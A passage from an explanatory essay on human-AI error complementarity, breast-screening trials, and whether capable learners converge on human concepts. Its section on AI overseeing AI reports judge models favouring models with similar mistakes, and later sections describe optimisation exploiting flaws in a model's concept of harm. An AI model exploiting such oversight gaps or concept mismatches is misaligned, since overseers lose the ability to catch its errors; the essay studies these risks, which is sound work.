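|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Tossing a coin would leave this team 90% accurate. If one member is more accurate than the other, the team has to do better than that member alone.

### A weaker person can help more than a stronger machine

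*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with 13 classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Although the classifiers had learned from the workers' imperfect labels for other photographs, they were more accurate (84.5 to 90.0%) than the workers (about 82%). The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when the researchers trained them on different people's labels or used different network designs, and these mistakes differed from the ones people made.

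The table shows what three possible partners could add to a classifier that was 85.0% accurate. The shares that both the classifier and its partner got wrong are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Both wrong, if errors were unrelated | Both wrong in fact | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Three people voting | 91.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
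| The strongest classifier | 90.0% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 92.3% |

The strongest classifier was eight points more accurate than the person, but pairing it with the first classifier offered less room for improvement because the two classifiers made many of the same errors. The correlation between their errors was about 0.57, compared with 0.11 between the first classifier's errors and the person's.

The best possible accuracy assumes that the team always knows who is right. Liu and colleagues also tried a simple rule that kept the classifier's answer if its confidence was above 60% and otherwise used the partner's. With one person as the partner, accuracy rose from 85% to about 90%. With the most helpful machine, it rose to about 87%, less than the strongest classifier scored alone. The rule worked because the classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as their confidence fell, while people's accuracy hardly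 changed. The researchers chose the 60% threshold based on accuracy on the test photographs, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

The result is weaker evidence about perception than it seems. Three people voting reached 91% accuracy, close to what they would achieve if their errors were entirely unrelated. Many of the human errors were therefore probably individual slips, such as hurried clicks, which a machine wouldn't share even if it sorted images exactly as people do.

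### Accuracy, confidence and correlation

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) calculated how much adding a partner should improve accuracy. They showed distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object to 145 people and five convolutional networks. The people labeled each photograph and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

In their model, each observer has a hidden score for every label. The correct label tends to get a higher score, but noise can push a wrong label above it. The correlation *ρ* measures how far the two observers' scores rise and fall together, so it isn't the same as the correlation between their errors. If both observers are equally good, combining their scores gives

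signal of the pair = signal of one observer × √(2 / (1 + *ρ*))

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. The signal is how far the correct label stands out from the noise. It should therefore be about 20% stronger for a person and a network together than for either alone, but only about 8% stronger for two people together than for one.

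A much weaker partner adds too little to make up for its lower accuracy. Under the model's formula for unequal partners, with a correlation of 0.7 within each kind, two observers of the stronger kind do better than a mixed pair unless the weaker partner's signal is at least 79% as strong as the other's. In the experiments, too, mixed pairs beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. Beating both of those pairs is usually harder than beating the better member alone.

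Much of the benefit came from using confidence as well as labels. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were 63.6% accurate when the combining program received only the two labels. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when the program also received the person's confidence, 70.7% when it received the network's, and 72.2% when it received both. Because a program combined the answers in all these cases, nobody had to decide whether to believe the network's answer.

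### A threshold for shared errors

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a limit on how far errors can overlap before a team stops being worthwhile. For *K* possible labels it is approximately

maximum error correlation = 0.75 / √(*K* − 1)

This gives a limit of 0.75 for two labels, 0.25 for ten and 0.19 for sixteen. They tested the idea on 4,000 human-AI pairs, using photographs from Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below the limit gained an average of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy over their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

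The theory assumes that each observer's evidence follows a bell curve and that their confidence is reasonably well calibrated. The simple formula also assumes that both observers are about equally accurate and not much better than guessing. The theory covers only teams that choose using the two answers and confidences, so it leaves out discussion, through which a person and an AI might reach an answer neither had given.

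Guo and colleagues say that no rule of this kind can beat the better member when the correlation is above the limit, but this seems too strong. By Steyvers and colleagues' formula, two equally good observers gain something at any correlation below 1, as long as their confidence shows how strong their evidence is. Guo and colleagues also say that higher accuracy makes gains harder to achieve, although their own approximation raises the limit as accuracy rises. The limit is safer as a rough guide to when gains become too small to notice. By that guide, the person in Liu and colleagues' experiment (0.11) was a promising partner for the ten-label task and the strongest classifier (0.57) was not, though they were all far more accurate than the formula assumes.

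### What happens when people decide

When a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final choice, teams have done much worse than these models suggest they could. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in units of standard deviation to compare tasks with different scoring.

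| Comparison | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can improve just by copying a more accurate AI. On average, the teams got worse results than their better member, human or AI, would have got alone.

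Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks, from experiments by Cabrera and others, that show how much a team's accuracy depends on knowing whether to follow the person or the AI. The AI was 73% accurate on both. The fourth column is calculated on the assumption that the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Best possible team | Actual team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
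| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 88% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 95% | 90% |

On that assumption, each team could have beaten its better member by about 15 points. The bird team did so by nine points, while the hotel team fell four points short of its better member. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, teams may become harder to justify as AI improves, because the person will more often be the weaker member.

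The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the review's 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each decision, and the typical experiment had 30 decisions and no practice. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, teams did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways.

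### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of a human-AI team in medical imaging had a much better outcome. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

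These results are good evidence for this way of screening, but they don't show that different errors caused the improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Detection could have risen because the radiologists concentrated on the riskiest scans, because the marks drew their attention to places they would otherwise have skipped, or because the AI was more sensitive than a second radiologist. An AI that missed only cancers that radiologists also miss, but fewer of them, could have produced the same result.

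The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so although radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists, we can't tell whether they did better than the AI would have by itself.

Other screening research comes closer to showing that the errors differ. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system read 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. It flagged 25% of the cancers that the original readers had missed and that appeared between screenings. It flagged only about 6% of women without cancer, so indiscriminate flagging can't explain the 25%. But the system was also more sensitive overall than the first reader (54% against 44%), so part of its advantage was probably better detection in general.

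In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and scans that the AI flagged as risky went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the conventional approach. A third radiologist might also have helped, so a fair test would compare the AI with a person in that role.

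### Errors that are different but hard to anticipate

When an AI's errors differ from people's, there are more images on which one member of the team can correct the other. But people tend to expect a machine to see what they see, so they may trust it on the images where its errors are least like theirs. The table for two observers who are each 90% accurate shows how this can cancel the benefit. If their errors are unrelated and the person picks the right answer in 55% of disagreements, the team reaches 90.9%. If their errors overlap more, so that they disagree half as often, but the person can better tell when the AI is wrong and picks correctly in 70% of disagreements, the team reaches 91.8%. The AI with more human-like errors is then the better partner, although its best possible result is lower.

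An AI that is usually right can also mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), found evidence, mostly from small experiments, that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Doctors can make the opposite mistake too, and fail to use help that could greatly improve their answers. In a trial of written case descriptions, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

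Unfamiliar errors need not be hard to predict, though. In the experiment from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complicated. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were only one or two cents lower when the tool failed on simple diagrams, the less human pattern, than when it failed on complicated ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

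The researchers suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends on whether its errors match what they expected and how clearly they can see the pattern in those errors. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and use it without hesitation. In the experiment, a pattern of failures on the simplest diagrams was as easy to notice as one on the hardest. A classifier that fails because of a faint texture gives its user no such clear pattern.

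The bids measured how much people wanted to use the tool. They don't show whether people used it for the right tasks, which a team needs to be accurate. Someone who sees errors and then bids a little less for every diagram has become more cautious, but no better at telling the tool's good answers from its bad ones.

Software can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding when to consult the person, as in Liu and colleagues' confidence rule. The person then doesn't need to understand when the classifier tends to be wrong. But the rule can't help when the classifier is confident and wrong, which is when an independent observer would be most useful.

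### When the overseer is another AI

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, because people can't review everything. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this oversight can suffer when the models' errors are too similar. They compared language models using a stricter version of error consistency that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

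Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

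Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy. If that continues, a second model will be a weaker check just as people come to rely on it more. Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate on a task with two labels. About 1% of the answers they agree on are wrong if their errors are unrelated, but about 7% are wrong if their errors have a correlation of 0.57, as they did for Liu and colleagues' two classifiers. The overseer has no disagreement to investigate in these cases.

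When a larger model learned from a smaller model's labels, it also improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. All these findings are correlations from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good way to make a model's errors less similar to other models' without making it less capable. The findings still give an overseer a reason to keep a person in the process even when the person is less accurate than a second model, provided someone acts on the disagreements.

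### Separating different errors from unpredictable ones

An experiment could vary how much a person's and an AI's errors overlap without changing how easy the AI's errors are to predict. Researchers would first have many people label several thousand photographs to find out which ones people usually get wrong. They would then write the answers for a simulated AI assistant that is always 85% accurate. For some participants, its errors would fall mainly on photographs that people also get wrong, and for others on photographs that people find easy. In both groups, the errors would either follow a visible rule, such as occurring whenever the object is upside down, or have no pattern a person could see. Half the participants would learn the correct answer after each decision.

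Participants would give their own label before seeing the assistant's. The researchers could then fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table and count how often people chose correctly when only one of the two labels was right. To detect a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% reliably, they would need about 3,200 decisions in each group, and more if they took many from the same person.

If people did best with the assistant that failed on easy photographs, even when its failures followed no visible rule, the difference between human and AI errors would be worth preserving for its own sake. If they did best with it only when there was a rule to learn, developers should try to make errors predictable, whether or not they are human-like. Comparing people with a program that combined the same labels and confidences would show how much of any remaining loss came from leaving the choice to a person.

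Breast screening could provide evidence from real use on whether different mistakes make human-AI teams more accurate. Each radiologist would record a judgement before seeing the AI's, and the AI would score every scan independently. Some scans would go to a radiologist and the AI, and others to two radiologists. After two years of follow-up, researchers would know which cancers each reader had missed, and whether the AI added more than a second radiologist with the same overall sensitivity.

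## Whether capable learners converge on human abstractions

A classifier is useful as a second reader for a radiologist only as long as the two make different mistakes. Some researchers expect this difference to fade because they think the structure of the world favours certain concepts, which any sufficiently capable learner will find. If they are right, only early AI systems will have unfamiliar perceptual categories.

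### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing but keeps what matters for predicting other things. An astronomer can treat a star as a single heavy point, because the orbits of its planets depend on little else about it. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims:

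1. A few variables are enough to summarise how most parts of the world affect things far away from them.
2. People's everyday concepts, such as "tree" and "car", are mostly summaries of this kind.
3. Other learners, including AI systems, will come to use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's mathematical version sets two conditions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of a system and Λ a summary. Then Λ is natural if

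I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) ≈ 0, and

H(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0.

Here I is the information each part still gives about the other once someone knows the summary, and H is the uncertainty about the summary that remains after seeing one part. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times. A person who already knows which kind of coin it is learns nothing more about the last 500 flips from the first 500. Either half is also enough to identify the kind of coin, so two learners who saw different halves would arrive at the same summary.

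"Cat" meets these conditions less well. Half a photograph is usually enough to tell that the animal is a cat, but someone who knows this can still use the colour of its front half to predict the colour of its back half. "Ginger cat lying down" is a better summary. The mathematics describes which summaries different learners could share, but it doesn't show that the world contains many of them or that any particular human concept is one.

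*Convergence of abstractions* explains why the hypothesis appeals to people who work on AI safety. If the environment determines which abstractions a learner forms, a model that understands people well may already contain an accurate representation of human values. Developers could then build a fairly simple system that takes this representation as its goal, although the page says this plan is far from sufficient.

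Convergence would also make classifiers easier to oversee. An auditor who had worked out what one network counted as a pedestrian would know roughly what the next one counted as a pedestrian. The engineer who added photographs of cows on beaches to the training data would be describing the problem in categories that the network also used.

### One reality behind pictures and words

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn from more varied data, even if one network has seen only images and another only text. A network's representation of an item is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that item. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows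 of the same reality, and a good enough model of either should recover that reality.

Two networks' lists of numbers usually differ in length, and the numbers have no shared meaning, so researchers compare which items each network treats as similar:

1. They collect 1,024 images with captions.
2. For each image, they find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly.
3. For its caption, they find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
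4. They count how many items appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average the result over all the images.

For a photograph of a husky, the two lists might share only the wolf and the sled, which gives a score of 0.2. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. Huh and colleagues found that language models that scored better on language tests also shared more neighbours with vision models.

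Other evidence suggests that the shared structure is real. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a program that matched image categories to their names using only the pattern of similarities within each set, without labelled examples. It classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. CIFAR-10 has only ten quite different categories, though, so coarse similarities may have been enough to match them.

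### How much the models share

A larger model can score higher on some measures of similarity to another model without being more similar to it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. Global measures, which compare the similarities between all pairs of items, give even random data a positive score, and this score rises with the length of the lists of numbers that represent the items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more chances to match by luck, because two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

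Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that each image had the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. They took the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded as the threshold:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold

Suppose a small model has a raw similarity score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, while a large model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45. The small model's calibrated score is 0.14 and the large model's is 0.09, so calibration reverses their ranking.

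After calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think this rejection of global convergence is premature. They show that calibrating the best of many layer pairs can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the global measure still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They also point out that the measures differ in strictness. If one model puts three pictures at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a picture of a cat, and another puts them at 1, 4 and 16, the models rank the pictures in the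 same order but differ on two of the three distances.

Neighbour agreement also depends on how many pictures are searched. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched up to 15 million. A vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption naming the same make of car. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and most of the matches that remained in the larger collections were near-duplicate images. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to ten neighbours covering a much smaller region in a larger collection. That can't be the whole explanation, because two vision models, or two language models, kept much more of their agreement in the same test.

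Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved at reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions partly explain this. The usual dataset has short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. Across 21 language models, the correlation between performance on a general knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions of what each picture showed. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length. Twenty-one models are too few to measure such differences precisely, but similarity evidently still tends to rise with performance.

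The table converts the main results into the average number of shared neighbours out of ten.

| Models compared | Pictures to choose from | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1,024 | 0.1 |
| Vision and language, Wikipedia captions | 1,024 | 1.35 |
| The same two models, web images | 15 million | 0.08 |
| Vision and language, clean captions | 1,024 | more than 3 in the best cases |
| Two of the same kind | 1,024 | about 5 |

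The models with clean captions scored higher than CLIP, even though CLIP's developers trained it specifically to match images with text. A high score is therefore not the same as being good at that task.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a theory of why models agree on neighbours more than on distances. In this theory, each item has a few attributes, such as "furry", "animal" and "pet" for a cat, and good models learn the same attributes but give them different weights. Two items that share many attributes are neighbours in any such model, but their exact distance depends on the weights.

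The theory fits Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that adjusting only SigLIP's output brought its odd-one-out choices close to people's. The network must already have distinguished most of what people distinguish, but weighted those distinctions differently.

### Sharks, dolphins and shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, explains the same evidence more cautiously. It argues that learners come to share concepts when they have similar data, tasks and pressures, and that the concepts may diverge when one of these changes. The essay compares this to sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies despite very different ancestors because both have to swim fast through water. That shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks.

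The most widespread of these pressures is the need to save memory and computation. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, while describing it as one object takes only a few, such as its position and speed. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic and some notion of a solid object, but that "chair" and "promise" would be found mainly among aliens who had studied Earth or learned from human data.

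On ordinary data, this hypothesis and Wentworth's make similar predictions. They differ over whether a network's categories will still match human ones when a developer changes the network's design or something optimises hard against it. The essay's main example is the multi-resolution classifier, but later attacks removed most of its robustness. Adversarial training is a better example, because attacks designed with robust networks fool people far more often than attacks designed with ordinary ones. Ordinary and robust networks can learn from the same photographs, so the photographs alone don't determine how human-like a network's categories will be.

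The essay applies this to moral concepts. Some people think that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 behaves so well because it learned a general concept of good in training. If that concept is natural, it should hold up as AI systems become more powerful, and giving them more responsibility is less risky. If it is merely convergent, the model's idea of good could match ours in nearly every familiar case and still differ from it under strong optimisation. The essay leaves open which is true.

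One commenter objects that the essay never clearly separates features of the world from concepts that all learners under similar pressures would use. The commenter thinks the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. If so, the distinction makes little practical difference. The commenter still guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction.

Another commenter points out that whether things form a group depends on how one measures similarity. Colours that are close when measured by red, green and blue can be far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. A natural grouping would therefore need a natural measure. A defender replies with a plot of dots drawn from two sources and then smoothly distorted until no clusters are visible. The dots still contain evidence of two sources, because a reversible change of coordinates doesn't remove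 it. This shows that a concept can be present in data without depending on one measure of similarity. But the defender admits that people can't find the two sources by eye, so a learner could miss them too.

### Senses, goals and instruments

Some critics think abstractions depend mostly on the learner. A system with a black-and-white camera has no use for "blue". Goals can shape abstractions too. For example, two players with the same abilities might play a game on the same small grid of black and white squares. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and so learns to think in halves. The other scores for black squares in the centre and white ones around the edge, and so learns "centre" and "edge" instead.

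Defenders reply that if both played on one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. People have also learned to read the dances honeybees use to tell each other where food is, although bees have very different bodies and goals. But this took years of deliberate study. Such cases show that a capable learner can acquire another's concepts when it has a reason to, but not that it will use them by default.

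Another criticism is that the data reflect human senses and interests. People build cameras for human eyes, point them at human-sized things that interest them, and write about the same things. A vision model and a language model that agree about cars may have learned how people picture and describe cars, rather than how reality is divided at every scale. Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic interpretation for similar reasons. They accept that models share structure, but think this structure could come from the learning algorithms, human brains, or conditions on Earth.

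Models of small molecules develop similar representations even when they learn from different kinds of chemical data, and the similarity grows as the models improve. This is some evidence against attributing convergence entirely to the way people compose photographs, although chemists did choose what to record.

For someone overseeing a classifier of street scenes, it may not matter whether "car" is a category in the world or only in human perception, since the classifier will be used on human streets. The criticism matters more for X-rays and satellite images, which people have less everyday experience of. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical or aerial images relied on a different mix of cues from networks trained on ordinary photographs.

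### Three claims that people run together

"AI systems are converging" can mean that models resemble one another, that models resemble people, or that the resemblance holds up when someone searches for exceptions. Each can be true without the others. Two classifiers that label anything on grass a cow resemble each other, but they don't resemble people. A third classifier might match people's labels on every ordinary photograph but also label certain patches of static as cows, and a search for such patches would reveal the difference.

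There is good evidence that models resemble one another, at least for models of the same kind. They represent many of the same inputs as similar. Liu and colleagues' classifiers also shared many mistakes, which makes such models less able to catch each other's errors.

Similarity between two models' representations also doesn't show what those representations are of. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light, why does it represent a dog and not "dog or badly lit horse"? Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, which similarity scores don't measure. An auditor faces the same problem when two networks agree on "cow" but nobody has tested whether they are responding to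 the grass in the images.

Whether models resemble people needs its own tests. Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment (2025)* treats resemblance to brains as a separate prediction: if brains share the representation that models converge towards, then whatever makes models converge should also make them more like brains.

Perception gives this claim limited support. Models and people give most ordinary photographs the same labels, but this is weak evidence for a plain classifier, because its developers taught it those labels. Networks that learned from images without labels are better evidence, and they too have neighbours in common with language models. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model picked the odd one out among 1,854 objects. The researchers inferred the dimensions behind each set of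 choices, and found that the models' dimensions matched people's well and had clear meanings, such as "animal-related". Yet much newer models fell far short of people's own consistency on Athreya and Malladi's similar task. Human and model categories evidently overlap, but the extent depends on the task.

The claim that networks' abstractions still resemble human ones on inputs designed to test the resemblance has the least support. Tiny changes to an input can reverse an ordinary network's answer, and even robust networks respond differently from people to controversial stimuli.

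### Why a close match can fail under optimisation

Ordinary photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so two concepts can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still have different boundaries. This difference matters even without an attacker, because a system that searches for the option its own concept scores highest can end up choosing one on which the two concepts disagree.

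Suppose a system's concept of a good option matches ours for 99.9% of options, but it mistakenly gives its highest scores to the remaining 0.1%, which are bad. If it picks the best of ten options, it has about a 1% chance of choosing a bad one. With 1,000 options the chance is about 63%, and with 10,000 a bad choice is nearly certain. The risk grows only because the system searches more options, since its concept is equally accurate each time. More searching would not cause this harm if the bad options got average scores. Adversarial examples show that image classifiers can give very high scores to images they misclassify.

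Disagreement under optimisation is therefore evidence against the strong claim that capable learners converge on the same concepts with the same boundaries, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that their concepts have the same typical members.

Supporters of the strong form have several replies. Image classifiers learn from still pictures and a short list of labels, so they may not be the capable learners the hypothesis describes. A network might also contain a sound concept of a cat but convert it badly into a score, which Firestone would call a failure of performance. Nobody can run the same search on a human brain, so people's concepts may have weak points too.

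Li and colleagues found that newer models gained accuracy without gaining much error consistency with people, which makes the reply about capability less convincing. The reply about scores may well be correct, but it gives an overseer little reassurance, because a search for high-scoring options exploits errors in the score even if a better concept exists elsewhere in the network.

### From cats to harm

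A cat's features occur together for biological reasons, so an animal with a cat's whiskers nearly always has a cat's claws and gives rise to kittens if it breeds. Grouping cats together therefore helps a learner predict any of these features, whether or not its goals involve cats. The concept of harm covers events that have much less in common physically. A surgeon and an attacker may make similar cuts that differ in consent, purpose and what would have happened otherwise, and a photograph may show none of these differences.

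People also agree about which things are cats but disagree about whether a risky sport or a harsh truth harms someone, so there may be no single human concept of harm for a model to match. Similarly, Wentworth is more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that morality grew out of the needs of intelligent primates living in large groups. People in different cultures might then share a concept of good that intelligent ants would lack. Another replies that instincts and concepts are different. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless, yet they understand both ideas. By that reasoning, a language model could learn precisely what people mean by harm, because it has to predict what they write. Evidence about representations can't show whether the model would act on that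 concept.

Evidence from vision may be too pessimistic a guide to language models in some ways. An attacker can nudge every pixel value in an image by an amount nobody notices, but can't change a sentence without changing at least one character. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of text about harm. Bangachev and colleagues found that representations of common words agree more across models than those of rare words. Their results suggest that the noise in a representation falls with the square root of a word's frequency, so halving the noise takes four times as many occurrences. "Harm" is a common word, so this finding gives more reason to worry about rarer ideas, such as "coercive control". But the study measured agreement among models, which might all have learned the same distorted idea.

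Mistakes in a model's moral concepts are harder to detect than mistakes in its visual ones. Anyone can see that a model is wrong when it labels a patch of static a cat, but if a very capable system found an unusual plan that its concept of harm allowed and ours didn't, people might have to trace the plan's consequences for years to notice. Evidence from vision is therefore a reason to test moral concepts under optimisation, but it provides little basis for predicting the results.

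### Findings that would move each side

Some critics attribute convergence to human data, and researchers could test this by varying how human the training data is. They could train one model on ordinary web photographs, another on footage from cameras on wandering robots, and a third on sonar and infrared recordings of the same places. If all three made the same choices as people in odd-one-out tests, neither the way people frame photographs nor human eyesight could explain the agreement. If agreement with people fell steadily as the data became less human, that would support the critics' explanation.

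Supporters of natural abstractions should become less confident if searches for controversial stimuli keep succeeding as easily against more capable models, and more confident if the searches begin to fail without training meant to make them fail. Such failures would suggest that capability alone had moved the models' category boundaries. A commenter on the LessWrong essay proposes another test, training one learner on a second learner's answers and checking whether both extend those answers to new cases in the same way.

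Researchers could test whether language models share the human concept of harm by writing several thousand short scenarios and having a program search for variations on which two independently trained models confidently disagree. Many people would judge each variation, and the researchers would run the same search with a concrete concept such as "container" for comparison. If people mostly agreed about the harm scenarios while one of the models was confidently wrong, moral concepts would have the same weakness as visual ones. If the search found only scenarios that also divided people, the models' concept of harm would be about as good as the human one across the scenarios searched.
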